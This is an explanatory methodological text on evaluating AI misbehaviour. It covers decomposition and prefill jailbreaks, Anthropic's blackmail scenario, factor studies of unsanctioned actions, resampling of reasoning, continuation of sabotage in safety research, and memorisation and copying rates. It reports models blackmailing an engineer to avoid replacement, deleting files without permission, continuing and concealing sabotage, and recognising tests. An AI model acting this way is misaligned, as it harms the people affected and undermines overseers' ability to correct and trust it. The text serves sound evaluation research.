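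Glukhov and colleagues had a small model send requests to a larger, filtered model. The questions were multiple-choice and covered hazardous biology and chemistry. With one of the small models, splitting up the biology questions gave an average gain of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a conventional jailbreak. The filters also flagged splitting less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15. The advantage of splitting was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

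These figures are stronger evidence of the weakness of scoring replies one at a time than of real danger. A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer among its options, so the requester only has to recognise it. Using a fact also takes much more than knowing it, and a small model's prior knowledge is a poor substitute for an expert's. In a prefill test, the requester's "before" belief should be measured after they have read the whole prefill, or the measure will count information they supplied as a gain.

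### Who can write the start of a reply

A prefill is a realistic threat for a model with downloadable weights, because users control the whole input, including the model's side of the conversation, and can switch off any separate filters. Struppek and colleagues tested 50 such models. Among the large recent ones, nearly all gave a harmful answer to almost every request when the tester could try all 23 kinds of prefill, and the most resistant answered 75% of requests harmfully. A developer deciding whether to release weights should take these rates seriously, even if its own chat service would never accept a prefill.

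Hosted services differ in whether they accept prefills, where the user supplies the start of the model's reply. Claude models still reject them as of Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* still offers a trial feature that forces a reply to begin with supplied text, and it also accepts supplied reasoning. Huawei Cloud (2026) supports the same kind of completion for models it hosts. *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a documentation page for LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many providers, also lists Mistral and Anthropic but doesn't mention that newer Anthropic models reject prefills. Evaluators should therefore check the exact model and interface with a harmless request.

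Interfaces that accept prefills are for software developers, so a success rate with a prefill doesn't apply directly to people typing into an ordinary chat window. The result still matters for them because a model that samples its words at random will sometimes open with agreement by itself and, if it can't stop after starting, continue with the harmful answer. Qi and colleagues argue that this is why repeated sampling works as a jailbreak, and that some specially built prompts work by making such an opening more likely. Deeper safety training would make the model less likely to continue after such an opening, but a ban on prefills would not. An evaluator needs a separate test with plain requests to estimate how often ordinary users get harmful answers.

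## Scenarios that steer a model towards misbehaviour

An evaluator can steer a model without supplying any of the words or actions that the test looks for. The scenario might include a goal for the model, a threat to replace it, someone's secret in its inbox, or a task that another agent has already begun to sabotage. The model produces all of the misconduct that follows, so the evaluator has no supplied text to discount and must instead find out which features of the scenario changed the behaviour, and by how much.

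### The blackmail scenario

Anthropic (2025) published the best-known example in its system card for Claude Opus 4. Testers made the model an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair (passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog). They also used the system prompt to tell the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

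The testers therefore supplied a reason to act, a means of acting and an instruction to think about goals, and they closed off the alternatives. Quartz quotes Anthropic as explaining that it designed the scenario to leave the model no other options, and that such behaviours "show up only in exceptional circumstances". But nobody told the model to blackmail anyone. It connected the affair with the engineer's role in the replacement and wrote the threat on its own.

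Anthropic varied whether the replacement system shared the model's values. Blackmail was more common when the emails implied that it did not. When they said that it did, and that it was also more capable, the model still blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs, so the difference in values can have added at most 16 percentage points. Fortune (2025) reported that the model often resorts to blackmail "when threatened with being replaced", but both versions contained that threat, so comparing them can't show how much of the blackmail it caused.

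Later in 2025, a larger study by Lynch and colleagues varied the threat to the model and the conflict between its goal and the company's. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, who built on the study, both increased misconduct. Lynch and colleagues described the models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals". Critics objected to this kind of language as well as to the scenarios.

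### The parallel with ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings, but they had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

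A test scenario could influence a model in a similar way. Summerfield and colleagues' main example of an overused anecdote is GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker, which people often retell without mentioning that researchers helped the model.

They also argue that many studies lack proper controls. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which they accept as good evidence of cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though such moves could just be bad ones.

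One proposed control for scenarios that set two goals against each other is to test a similar conflict in a harmless story. Suppose a tester tells a model to finish its work no matter what and also to shut down, and the model sometimes keeps working. The tester could also tell it to recommend one dessert and then inform it that another is better. If the model wavers just as often about desserts, contradictory instructions are enough to explain the first result, without assuming a wish to survive. A comparable control for the blackmail scenario would keep the affair but replace the threat to the model with an ordinary business setback, such as a cancelled contract.

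Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the blackmail study shows models can produce harmful behaviour, but provides relatively little evidence of how often they would do so in less contrived situations. This seems right, and it weakens claims about the models' motives and how often they misbehave. It does less to weaken the claim that their safety training failed, because a model that follows its assigned goal too literally can still blackmail an engineer. A company that gives such a model access to its email needs to know that this is possible.

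### Varying twelve features independently

Järviniemi and colleagues designed their 2026 study partly to answer these criticisms. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, as do Summerfield and his colleagues. Järviniemi's team registered its research questions in advance and built 11 environments in which a model could act against human wishes without being told to. For example, an assistant that chooses which messages a chief executive sees could hide one that recommends shutting the assistant down. A spam filter could misclassify a security alert about an AI system.

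The researchers collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, varying up to 12 features in each environment. The strategic features included a stated goal, a conflict between the model's goal and people's, a threat of replacement, and whether the misconduct would work. The others included instructions to consult humans, the amount of irrelevant material and the date. A program set each feature at random, independently of the rest. Threats therefore appeared about equally often with and without a goal conflict, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each separately.

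They focused on changes in behaviour because a model's absolute rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on the environment. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the unsanctioned action in 89% of samples in one environment and in none of 1,448 samples in another. An average over the two would mostly reflect how many samples came from each.

To estimate the effects, they used logistic regression, which works with odds instead of probabilities. If a model misbehaves with probability *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). The regression assumes that

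odds = exp(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂)

Here *b* is a baseline for the model and environment, and each *c* is the contribution of one feature's current value. Changing a feature therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed number, called the odds ratio.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs without a goal conflict, and a conflict has an odds ratio of 2. The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert the rate to odds: 0.10/0.90 = 0.111.
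2. Multiply by the odds ratio: 0.111 × 2 = 0.222.
3. Convert back to a probability: 0.222/(1 + 0.222) = 0.182, or about 18%.

An odds ratio of about 2 corresponds to a rise from 1% to about 2%, or from 50% to about 67%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer this scale because a rise from 1% to 5% (an odds ratio of 5.2) is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54% (an odds ratio of 1.2), although both are four percentage points.

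This form of the regression assumes that a feature multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other features are. If a threat matters only when the model also has a goal to protect, the single odds ratio for threats will be too low for scenarios with a goal and too high for those without one. An evaluator who suspects this should add an interaction term for threat and goal.

### What the twelve features explained

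To compare the two groups of features, the researchers measured how much each group improved the regression's predictions. Call the improvement from the strategic features alone *A*, from the others alone *B*, and from all twelve *C*. The share of the explained behaviour that they credit to the strategic features is

(*A* − *B* + *C*) / 2*C*

If *A* is 60, *B* is 50 and *C* is 100, the share is 110/200, or 55%. This is the Shapley value described earlier, with the two groups of features as the participants.

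The strategic share was slightly over half on average, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear whether half is a lot. The share depends on how the researchers wrote each feature, since more alarming threats or weaker instructions could have raised it.

Stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions not to do things people would disapprove of, and instructions about acting independently had the largest individual effects. Of the statistically significant effects of stated goals and goal conflicts, 92% were increases in misconduct. Whether the misconduct would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence that the models were not choosing actions mainly for their consequences, though the clues about consequences were often subtle, such as a calendar entry for a meeting later that day.

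Even a large effect may have an innocent explanation that can't be seen from the odds ratio alone. In one environment, a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned. The three Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for clarification first when there was one. The researchers found nothing obviously misaligned in the models' reasoning, and suggest that asking may be a sensible response to a tense situation.

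### Scenarios tuned until misconduct appears

When Järviniemi and colleagues first ran their environments, they typically saw no misconduct, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared. This is common in the field and acceptable if the aim is only to show that a safeguard can fail. It becomes a problem when the tester then uses the tuned scenario to study why the misconduct happened, which the researchers call circular analysis.

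Suppose one draft scenario in 20 makes a model misbehave in half its runs, because of an accident of wording unrelated to threats, and the others never do. A tester writes drafts that each contain a threat to the model until one produces misbehaviour, then deletes the threat. If any sizeable edit disturbs that wording, the edited draft is no more likely to produce misbehaviour than a new one, so 19 times out of 20 the rate falls from 50% to zero. The threat appears to have caused the misbehaviour, even though deleting a paragraph about office parking would have had the same effect.

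Deleting the parking paragraph and running the draft again would expose the mistake. Rerunning the original draft would not, because it does produce misconduct half the time. Evaluators can also repeat the comparison in scenarios they did not tune.

Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem during tuning by trying each change on random combinations of the 12 features and on randomly chosen models, so they were not searching only for scenarios that worked with a threat. They therefore think their comparisons between features are sound. But the environments still came from a search for misconduct, and some models' outputs expressed suspicion of a test, so the effects may differ in ordinary use.

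Lynch and colleagues also listed the changes they made to bring out misconduct. If they made those changes with the threat in place, the changes could account for some of the threat's apparent effect.

### Resampling from a chosen point

Evaluators can also start from a run that ended in misconduct and look for the step that made it likely. They keep the transcript up to a chosen point, have the model continue from there many times, and record how often the continuations end in misconduct. They then repeat this from other points in the transcript.

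Suppose an agent reads some emails, notices an affair, writes a plan and sends a threat. Continuations end in blackmail 20% of the time if they start before the agent notices the affair, 25% if they start just after it notices, and 90% if they start after it writes the plan. Writing the plan raises the chance of blackmail most. With 100 continuations from each point, the difference between 20% and 25% could easily be chance.

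In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied a version of this to the blackmail scenario. They used four open-weight models that write out their reasoning before acting. For each model, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence of the reasoning. They then compared continuations where the model wrote something similar to the original sentence with those where it wrote something different.

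Models often returned to a deleted idea a few sentences later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the reasoning and counted the rounds this took. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", usually disappeared after one to four rounds. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes only slightly, with a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome that starts at 50%, that is a change of about two to four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan to use the affair had larger effects.

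Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival were mostly rationalisations, and that self-preservation may not have driven the blackmail. The second conclusion is less well supported than the first, because they removed what the model wrote about the threat but left the emails containing the threat in the prompt.

In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a note that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the professor, then gave the model the same question without the note, followed by longer and longer portions of that reasoning. The model usually chose the wrong answer gradually more often as the portions grew. The note had apparently biased many small steps without being mentioned in any of them, and a threat of replacement could work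 in the same way. An evaluator has to remove the threat from the prompt to find out whether it does.

Inserting new sentences into a model's reasoning is a less reliable test. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or taken from other runs had almost no effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. If an evaluator inserts a sentence and sees no change, the result may therefore show only that the model ignores text that doesn't fit its reasoning.

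The same caution applies to edited records of real events. Anthropic examined security incidents in which its models attacked real systems during exercises. In one, the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. This is evidence that the mistaken belief doesn't fully explain the behaviour. The evidence would be weaker if the edited transcript still contained much of the model's earlier reasoning about a simulation.

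### Comparing models on old transcripts

Developers also use resampling to compare a new model with an old one. For its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic collected sessions from its coding agent, Claude Code, in which a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each transcript just before the original destructive action and had both Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 generate the next step. Each model took a destructive action less than half the time.

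Anthropic selected only moments at which a model had already gone wrong, so those rates do not estimate how often the models delete files in normal work. The selection can also favour a new model, because transcripts of the old model's mistakes will not reveal any equally serious mistakes the new model makes in different situations. Anthropic acknowledges this bias and used transcripts from both models. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets, but the size of its advantage depended heavily on the set.

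### Continuing misconduct that has already begun

A tester can also cut the transcript after the misconduct has started and see whether the model continues it, stops or reports it. This resembles a prefill in a jailbreak test, but the tester can supply whole turns and completed actions.

External testers ran such a test on Mythos Preview, using it as an agent in AI safety research. They saw no case of it undermining the research when nothing in the record pointed to misconduct. When the record already contained small acts of sabotage, an early version of the model actively continued them in 12% of cases, and a later version in 7%. The table compares the early version with two older models.

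| | Mythos Preview, early version | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued the sabotage | 12% | 3% | 4% |
| Output did not match the reasoning (share of continued cases) | 65% | 5% | 8% |
| Mentioned a possible test when continuing a record | 2.2% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Mentioned a possible test when starting fresh | 12% | 0% | 16% |

All three models received records of sabotage, so the difference between 12% and 3% is due more to the models than to the testers' help. The difference between 12% and zero, for the same model, is mostly due to the record. The second row is the most worrying because it suggests that when Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it often hid what it was doing. But that row covers only the minority of cases in which a model continued, so the percentages for the older models could be based on very few examples.

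The testers warn that the continuation rate doesn't directly predict behaviour in real use, where a model would first have to start the sabotage. The rate matters more when an agent takes over work from another agent or an earlier session, because the records it inherits may already contain misconduct. The zero also needs caution, since Mythos Preview may have behaved well partly because it recognised a test. When asked, it could tell real sessions from imitations made with the test software 78% of the time.

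Anthropic said it was disappointed by the continuation rate but considered it a fairly narrow weakness. The tendencies to start misbehaviour and to continue it can also change in opposite directions between models. In a later system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 took fewer risky actions on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6 but was slightly more susceptible to prefills. Combining the two measures in one score could hide either change.

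### Whether models notice that the earlier turns are not theirs

A model might stop the misconduct because it objects to the behaviour, or because it recognises that somebody else wrote the earlier turns. In the second case, the test could make the model look safer than it is, since it might still continue misconduct it began itself.

Wang and colleagues had models continue transcripts of serious misconduct and then asked whether they had written the earlier turns. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered no in 88% of cases. However, a model might answer no about anything shameful, including text it had written. The study had no control for this because the researchers could not easily get the model to produce such misconduct itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would answer no about its own.

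Tests with harmless material show this worry is reasonable. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 records of programming work, it denied producing nearly all of the other models' work, but also most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful work than failed work. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had accidentally left hidden formatting marks in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned these marks as a clue, and its answers changed considerably when the researchers removed them.

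The researchers got cleaner evidence by replacing one of the assistant's turns in existing conversations with text from another source. Opus 4.6 was the best of 14 models at spotting the replaced turns, with a score of 0.80. This means it would rate a random replaced turn as more suspicious than a random original one 80% of the time. Guessing would give 0.50. But when the researchers simply asked for a continuation, the models almost never remarked on the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

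The supplied turns may influence a model even if it doesn't comment on them. In Wang and colleagues' tests with harmless preferences, how well a model detected inserted text was almost unrelated to how often it moved away from the inserted position (a correlation of 0.08). Rewriting the text in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to detect it, but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. Evaluators should therefore report detection and continuation separately.

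The question itself can also make a model suspect that someone else wrote part of its output. Asvin G. and Lindsey told models that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of the reply, and listed signs to look for, such as an abrupt change of style. A test with this kind of instruction measures what a model can detect when it is looking for inserted text. Wang and colleagues found that warning models in advance made them better at detecting and resisting inserted text, but also more likely to disown text that nobody had changed. In a continuation test, the evaluator should ask about authorship only after the model has acted, as Wang and colleagues did with the transcripts of misconduct.

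## Estimating what a model does unprompted

A propensity is a rate over a stated set of inputs, so an evaluator who calls behaviour "unprompted" has to name the inputs. Even a model that gets no text from a user starts from a system prompt or a marker for the beginning of a document. The inputs could be ordinary requests, everyday sentences, a sample of real conversations or that marker alone. The choice can change the measured rate substantially. OLMo 3, a model with public training data, copied long passages of that data about 50 times as often when given only the marker as when given everyday sentences.

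### Five kinds of input for the same models

That result comes from Barmina and colleagues, who tested three models. Comma has 7 billion parameters and learned from openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma after further training, two-thirds of it on Danish text. OLMo 3 32B comes from a different developer and learned from about 6 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. All three have had only pretraining. The researchers gave each model five kinds of input:

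1. **No prompt:** only the marker that starts a document.
2. **One word:** a very common word, such as "The".
3. **An everyday sentence:** from a collection written by volunteers.
4. **A related sentence:** from a source the model had not seen, chosen for its similarity to the training data.
5. **A prefix:** the first 50 tokens of a randomly chosen training document.

They generated 10,000 outputs for each kind of input. This came to 200,000 because they tested DFM Decoder against its English and Danish data separately. A program then searched the full training data for every stretch of every output. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, excluding loops of one repeated phrase.

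| Input | Comma | DFM Decoder, English data | DFM Decoder, Danish data | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| One word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Related sentence | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Prefix | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

DFM Decoder's figure is only 1.9% because the model mostly writes Danish when it gets no prompt. Prompting it with one English word raised the figure to 6.5%.

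Before the test, the researchers removed every sentence that appeared word for word in the training data. For OLMo 3, that was 826 of the 2,000 everyday sentences. This prevents an ordinary sentence from acting as a prefix, but real users also type common sentences, so the measured rates for everyday sentences may be slightly lower than the rates in real use.

The researchers sampled ten outputs per prompt, which shows how the copying is spread across prompts. If every prefix were equally likely to lead to a long match, a rate of 9.0–13.6% per output would mean that 61–77% of prefixes produced at least one match in ten tries. Only 21–36% did, so a minority of prefixes accounts for most of the copying. For everyday sentences, an even spread would give about 4–9%, and the observed figure was close, at 3–7%. Long matches after everyday sentences are therefore rare but not confined to a few unusual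 prompts, so an evaluator couldn't prevent most of them by blocking a short list of prompts.

### A score for comparing two kinds of test

Barmina and colleagues summarise the comparison in a propensity score:

score = *p* / (*p* + *c*)

Here *p* is the amount of the behaviour in the propensity test, and *c* is the amount in the capability test, which here uses prefixes. Both use the same measure, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means the behaviour is equally common in the two tests, and a higher score means it is more common without elicitation. If neither test finds any, the score is 0 by convention.

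For OLMo 3, the researchers used a version of near-verbatim recall, which Ahmed and colleagues applied to whole novels. This version measures the average share of an output's words that fall within nearly exact matches to a training document. It was 0.025 with no prompt and 0.009 with prefixes, so the score is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.009), or about 0.74. With everyday or related sentences, all the models scored between 0.02 and 0.20.

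The score does not measure how common the behaviour is. A model that copied 75% of its words without a prompt and 26% after a prefix would also score about 0.74. The score is also unstable when *p* and *c* are both small. If *c* is 0.004, a rise in *p* from 0.002 to 0.003 moves the score from 0.33 to 0.43. Barmina and colleagues therefore always publish *p* and *c* beside it.

A loose measure can also mislead. When the researchers counted any output that occurred in full in a training document, DFM Decoder scored 0.61 when prompted with everyday English sentences, higher than with prefixes. But most of these outputs were very short, such as "Thank you!". When the researchers required a match of at least 50 tokens, the score for everyday sentences fell to 0.

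### Why prefixes did not set an upper limit

OLMo 3 copied far more with no prompt than with prefixes, even though a capability test should bring out the most a model can do. This happened because the prefix test averages over documents, and the model had not memorised most of them. After a prefix, the models produced the document's true next 50 tokens in only 1.0–2.2% of outputs, and most of the long matches came from other documents.

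Without a prompt, the model isn't tied to a randomly chosen document, so it tends to start on text that was common in training. In a sample of 100 matching OLMo 3 outputs, weighted towards the longest matches, 72 were coding exercises or other code. About half of Comma's matching outputs were software licences and code. DFM Decoder often wrote formulaic notices, such as auction announcements, in the style of Danish newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries.

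This text is less sensitive than a private letter or a novel. Removing code lowers OLMo 3's rate of long matches with no prompt from 41.4% to 8.7%, compared with 6.3% for prefixes. Repetition in the training data doesn't fully explain the matches. Among matches whose first 50 tokens occur only once in the training data, Comma's rate was still 6.6% with no prompt and 5.1% with prefixes.

Finding a true upper limit would require a much larger search for the most effective prompt for each text. Chatbot users also wouldn't see the 41.4% rate, because a chatbot receives a conversation and has had post-training, which Barmina and colleagues warn could change these rates in either direction.

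### Copying in answer to ordinary requests

Chatbots also copy when people ask for ordinary writing. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, wrote or collected 3,696 harmless prompts for 15 tasks, such as writing a travel blog post, a film review or a tutorial. They gave the prompts to chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all since superseded. The developers do not publish their training data, so the researchers searched for matches in 10 terabytes of web text. They did not count text that was already in the prompt.

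On average, 7–15% of the characters in a model's answers belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the web. Fifty characters is only eight to ten words. Some of the strings were distinctive, but others were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse".

Aerni and colleagues estimated in two ways how much of the overlap was ordinary phrasing. They compared news articles that the models wrote about events before and after their training cutoffs. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which suggests that roughly half of it would have occurred anyway. They also compared the models' responses with what people had written online for the same kinds of request. The median human text had no overlap, while the median for some models was as high as 7.5%.

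The human comparison makes the models look better than it should, because some of the human writing was copied. People's film reviews had an average overlap of over 7%, but the researchers found that 122 of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap were copies of older reviews. A baseline of human writing should be checked for plagiarism, just as control texts should be checked for quotations.

Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of the models' texts contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. The longest included 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes and 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server. Telling the models not to copy existing text cut the average overlap for Llama 3.1 from about 16% to 6%, but some outputs still contained copied strings of 600 to 700 characters. So the average overlap can fall a lot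 while the outputs most likely to cause trouble remain.

### Searching for ordinary prompts that trigger a behaviour

Copying varied widely between tasks. Explanatory writing contained three to ten times as much matching text as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27% overlap. Aerni and colleagues weighted tasks equally within each type of writing, and types equally in the total, so their overall figure of 7–15% depends on which tasks they included, such as encyclopedia articles, letters and reviews.

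To estimate a rate for real use, an evaluator has to weight each kind of input by how often people send it:

overall rate = sum of (share of real inputs of that kind × rate for that kind)

Suppose 2% of users' requests are for tutorials, and 1% of the answers to them contain a long copied passage, compared with 0.01% of all other answers. The overall rate is 0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.01%, or about 0.03%. A test with equal numbers of tutorials and other requests would give about 0.5%, roughly 17 times the overall rate.

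Aerni and colleagues checked their mixture against about 73,000 real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and found similar overlap. This is good evidence that their average was not just a result of the prompts they chose, although the models in those conversations were older.

The same weighting applies when an evaluator searches for prompts that trigger a behaviour. Barmina and colleagues' related sentences came from a simple search of this kind. None contained training text, but the researchers picked the sentences most similar to it, and the rate of long matches in the Danish test rose from 0.4% to 2.8%. They also describe earlier work in which researchers gave open models random five-token snippets of Wikipedia. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the tokens the models then wrote belonged to copied passages of at least 50 tokens.

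A search like this can prove that ordinary text is enough to set off a behaviour, which a test with prefixes can't. Estimating the overall rate also requires knowing how often such text appears in real conversations. If a search finds a kind of question that triggers the behaviour 20% of the time, and one real conversation in 100,000 contains such a question, then those questions account for two cases per million conversations.

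### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The most direct evidence comes from the logs of a service in use, but companies rarely let outsiders see them. One exception came from a copyright lawsuit, in which a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the *New York Times* and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with personal details removed. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, OpenAI had proposed to search for conversations involving the publishers instead of handing over all 20 million. The judges' rejection of that proposal matters for measurement because nobody could calculate a rate from the matching conversations alone.

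The results are now partly public. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September, reports that the company's expert found 24 conversations, or 1.2 per million, in which ChatGPT reproduced the publishers' articles word for word. It also reports that the experts for the *Times* and the Daily News group found 1.1 per million, and that those for the other publishers found fewer. It lists the longest copied passages as 29 and 43 words.

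OpenAI also had to hand over 88 million conversations from before it began filtering out copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (March 2026). PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports a total of 68 alleged cases in 108 million conversations, apparently the two sets combined. That is about 0.6 per million, so the rate in the older logs does not seem to be much higher.

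These figures are thousands of times lower than any in Barmina and colleagues' table, but they measure something much narrower. They count only articles from five groups of publishers, while Barmina and colleagues counted any text in the training data. Their denominator also includes every conversation about recipes, homework and spreadsheets.

Random error is a minor concern, since with 24 cases the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. OpenAI says that over a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation a week, a rate of 1.2 per million would produce about 1,200 cases a week. The logs date from December 2022 to November 2024, so the current rate could be higher or lower.

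Whether the sample represents all conversations is a harder question. It leaves out temporary and deleted chats and those of business customers on the Enterprise plan, as the law firm Anderson Kill points out. In a motion for sanctions in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in court, alleged further problems:

- **Deletions.** OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, and continued after the court told it to stop.
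- **Substitutions.** OpenAI replaced over a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers say this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up web pages.
- **Redactions.** OpenAI used an AI tool that made over 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation.

These are one side's allegations. According to PPC Land, the judge had not ruled on the motion by 4 September, when both sides asked for judgment without a trial. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied with the order to produce the logs and removed personal details to protect users.

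Missing conversations would matter most if they differed from the rest. The publishers have argued that people who use ChatGPT to get round a paywall are especially likely to delete the chat. Suppose a third of all conversations are missing and articles appear in them ten times as often as in the others. The true rate would be (2/3 × 1.2) + (1/3 × 12), or 4.8 per million, four times the measured rate. Redactions could also hide cases, because news articles contain many names and a search for identical words fails wherever a name has been masked.

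As with the misdirected phone numbers described earlier, a match in a log is evidence of memorisation only if neither the user nor a retrieved web page supplied the text.

The overall rate can be much lower than the rate among people who ask for an article. Suppose users ask for the text of an article in one conversation in 10,000. An overall rate of 1.2 per million would then mean that 1.2% of those requests succeed. If users ask in only one conversation in 100,000, 12% succeed. A publisher worried about paywalls needs the rate among people who ask, while a user worried about copying an article by accident needs the overall rate.

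### What a test with no cases can rule out

Many tests find no cases at all, and readers may take this to mean that the behaviour never happens. From the formula for repeated attempts, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent trials at a rate of *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For large *n*, it is close to

3 / *n*

| Trials with no cases | Upper bound on the rate | Cases per million uses at that rate |
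|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

A behaviour that never appears in 10,000 trials could still occur 300 times per million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a sample much too small to catch a behaviour can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

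The bound assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated outputs from the same prompt often are not independent. OpenAI's expert also ran prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles through the company's models and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. Dividing 3 by 68,000 gives a bound of 44 cases per million outputs. But a model has either memorised an article or not, so the roughly 96 outputs on one article reveal little about the next article. The bound on the share of articles that such prompts could get the models to copy must therefore use 710 trials, which gives 0.42%. The publishers' claims cover about 10.8 million articles, so the result is compatible with such prompts producing copies of up to about 45,000 of them.

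Imperfect scoring also weakens the bound. If a judge catches only 30% of harmful answers, as HarmBench did in the comparison of judges described earlier, the evaluator must divide the bound by 0.3. Ten thousand answers with no flags would then give an upper bound of 0.1% instead of 0.03%.

The trials also have to resemble the situations the evaluator will apply the result to. If a test leaves out the inputs that cause the problem behaviour, no formula can correct for that. For example, testing a model on ten thousand polite questions about cooking puts no useful limit on what it does when it is working as an agent and its task goes wrong.

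### Forecasting from the most effective queries

A developer may want to know what will happen across a million queries after testing only a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by measuring the probability that each query produces the behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. An ordinary test would record most of these queries simply as failures to produce it. Their method has four steps:

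1. Collect queries of the kind the model will receive.
2. Estimate each query's probability of producing the behaviour, either from many sampled outputs or from the model's token probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and fit a curve that relates each to how rare such a query is.
4. Extend the curve to queries too rare to have appeared in the test.

Along the curve, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor, which is one half in the invented example below.

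| How rare the query is | Log₁₀ of its probability | Probability of the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −4 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2 | 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 32% | Forecast |

A test that sampled one output for each of 1,000 such queries would probably find no harmful output. Even so, the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries may produce one about a third of the time. That query would contribute as much expected harm as 3,200 queries at 0.01% each, so the method concentrates on the queries most likely to produce harmful output.

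Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a model without safeguards write 100,000 queries. They then used a test of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of the target output among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested two older Claude models and their base versions.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

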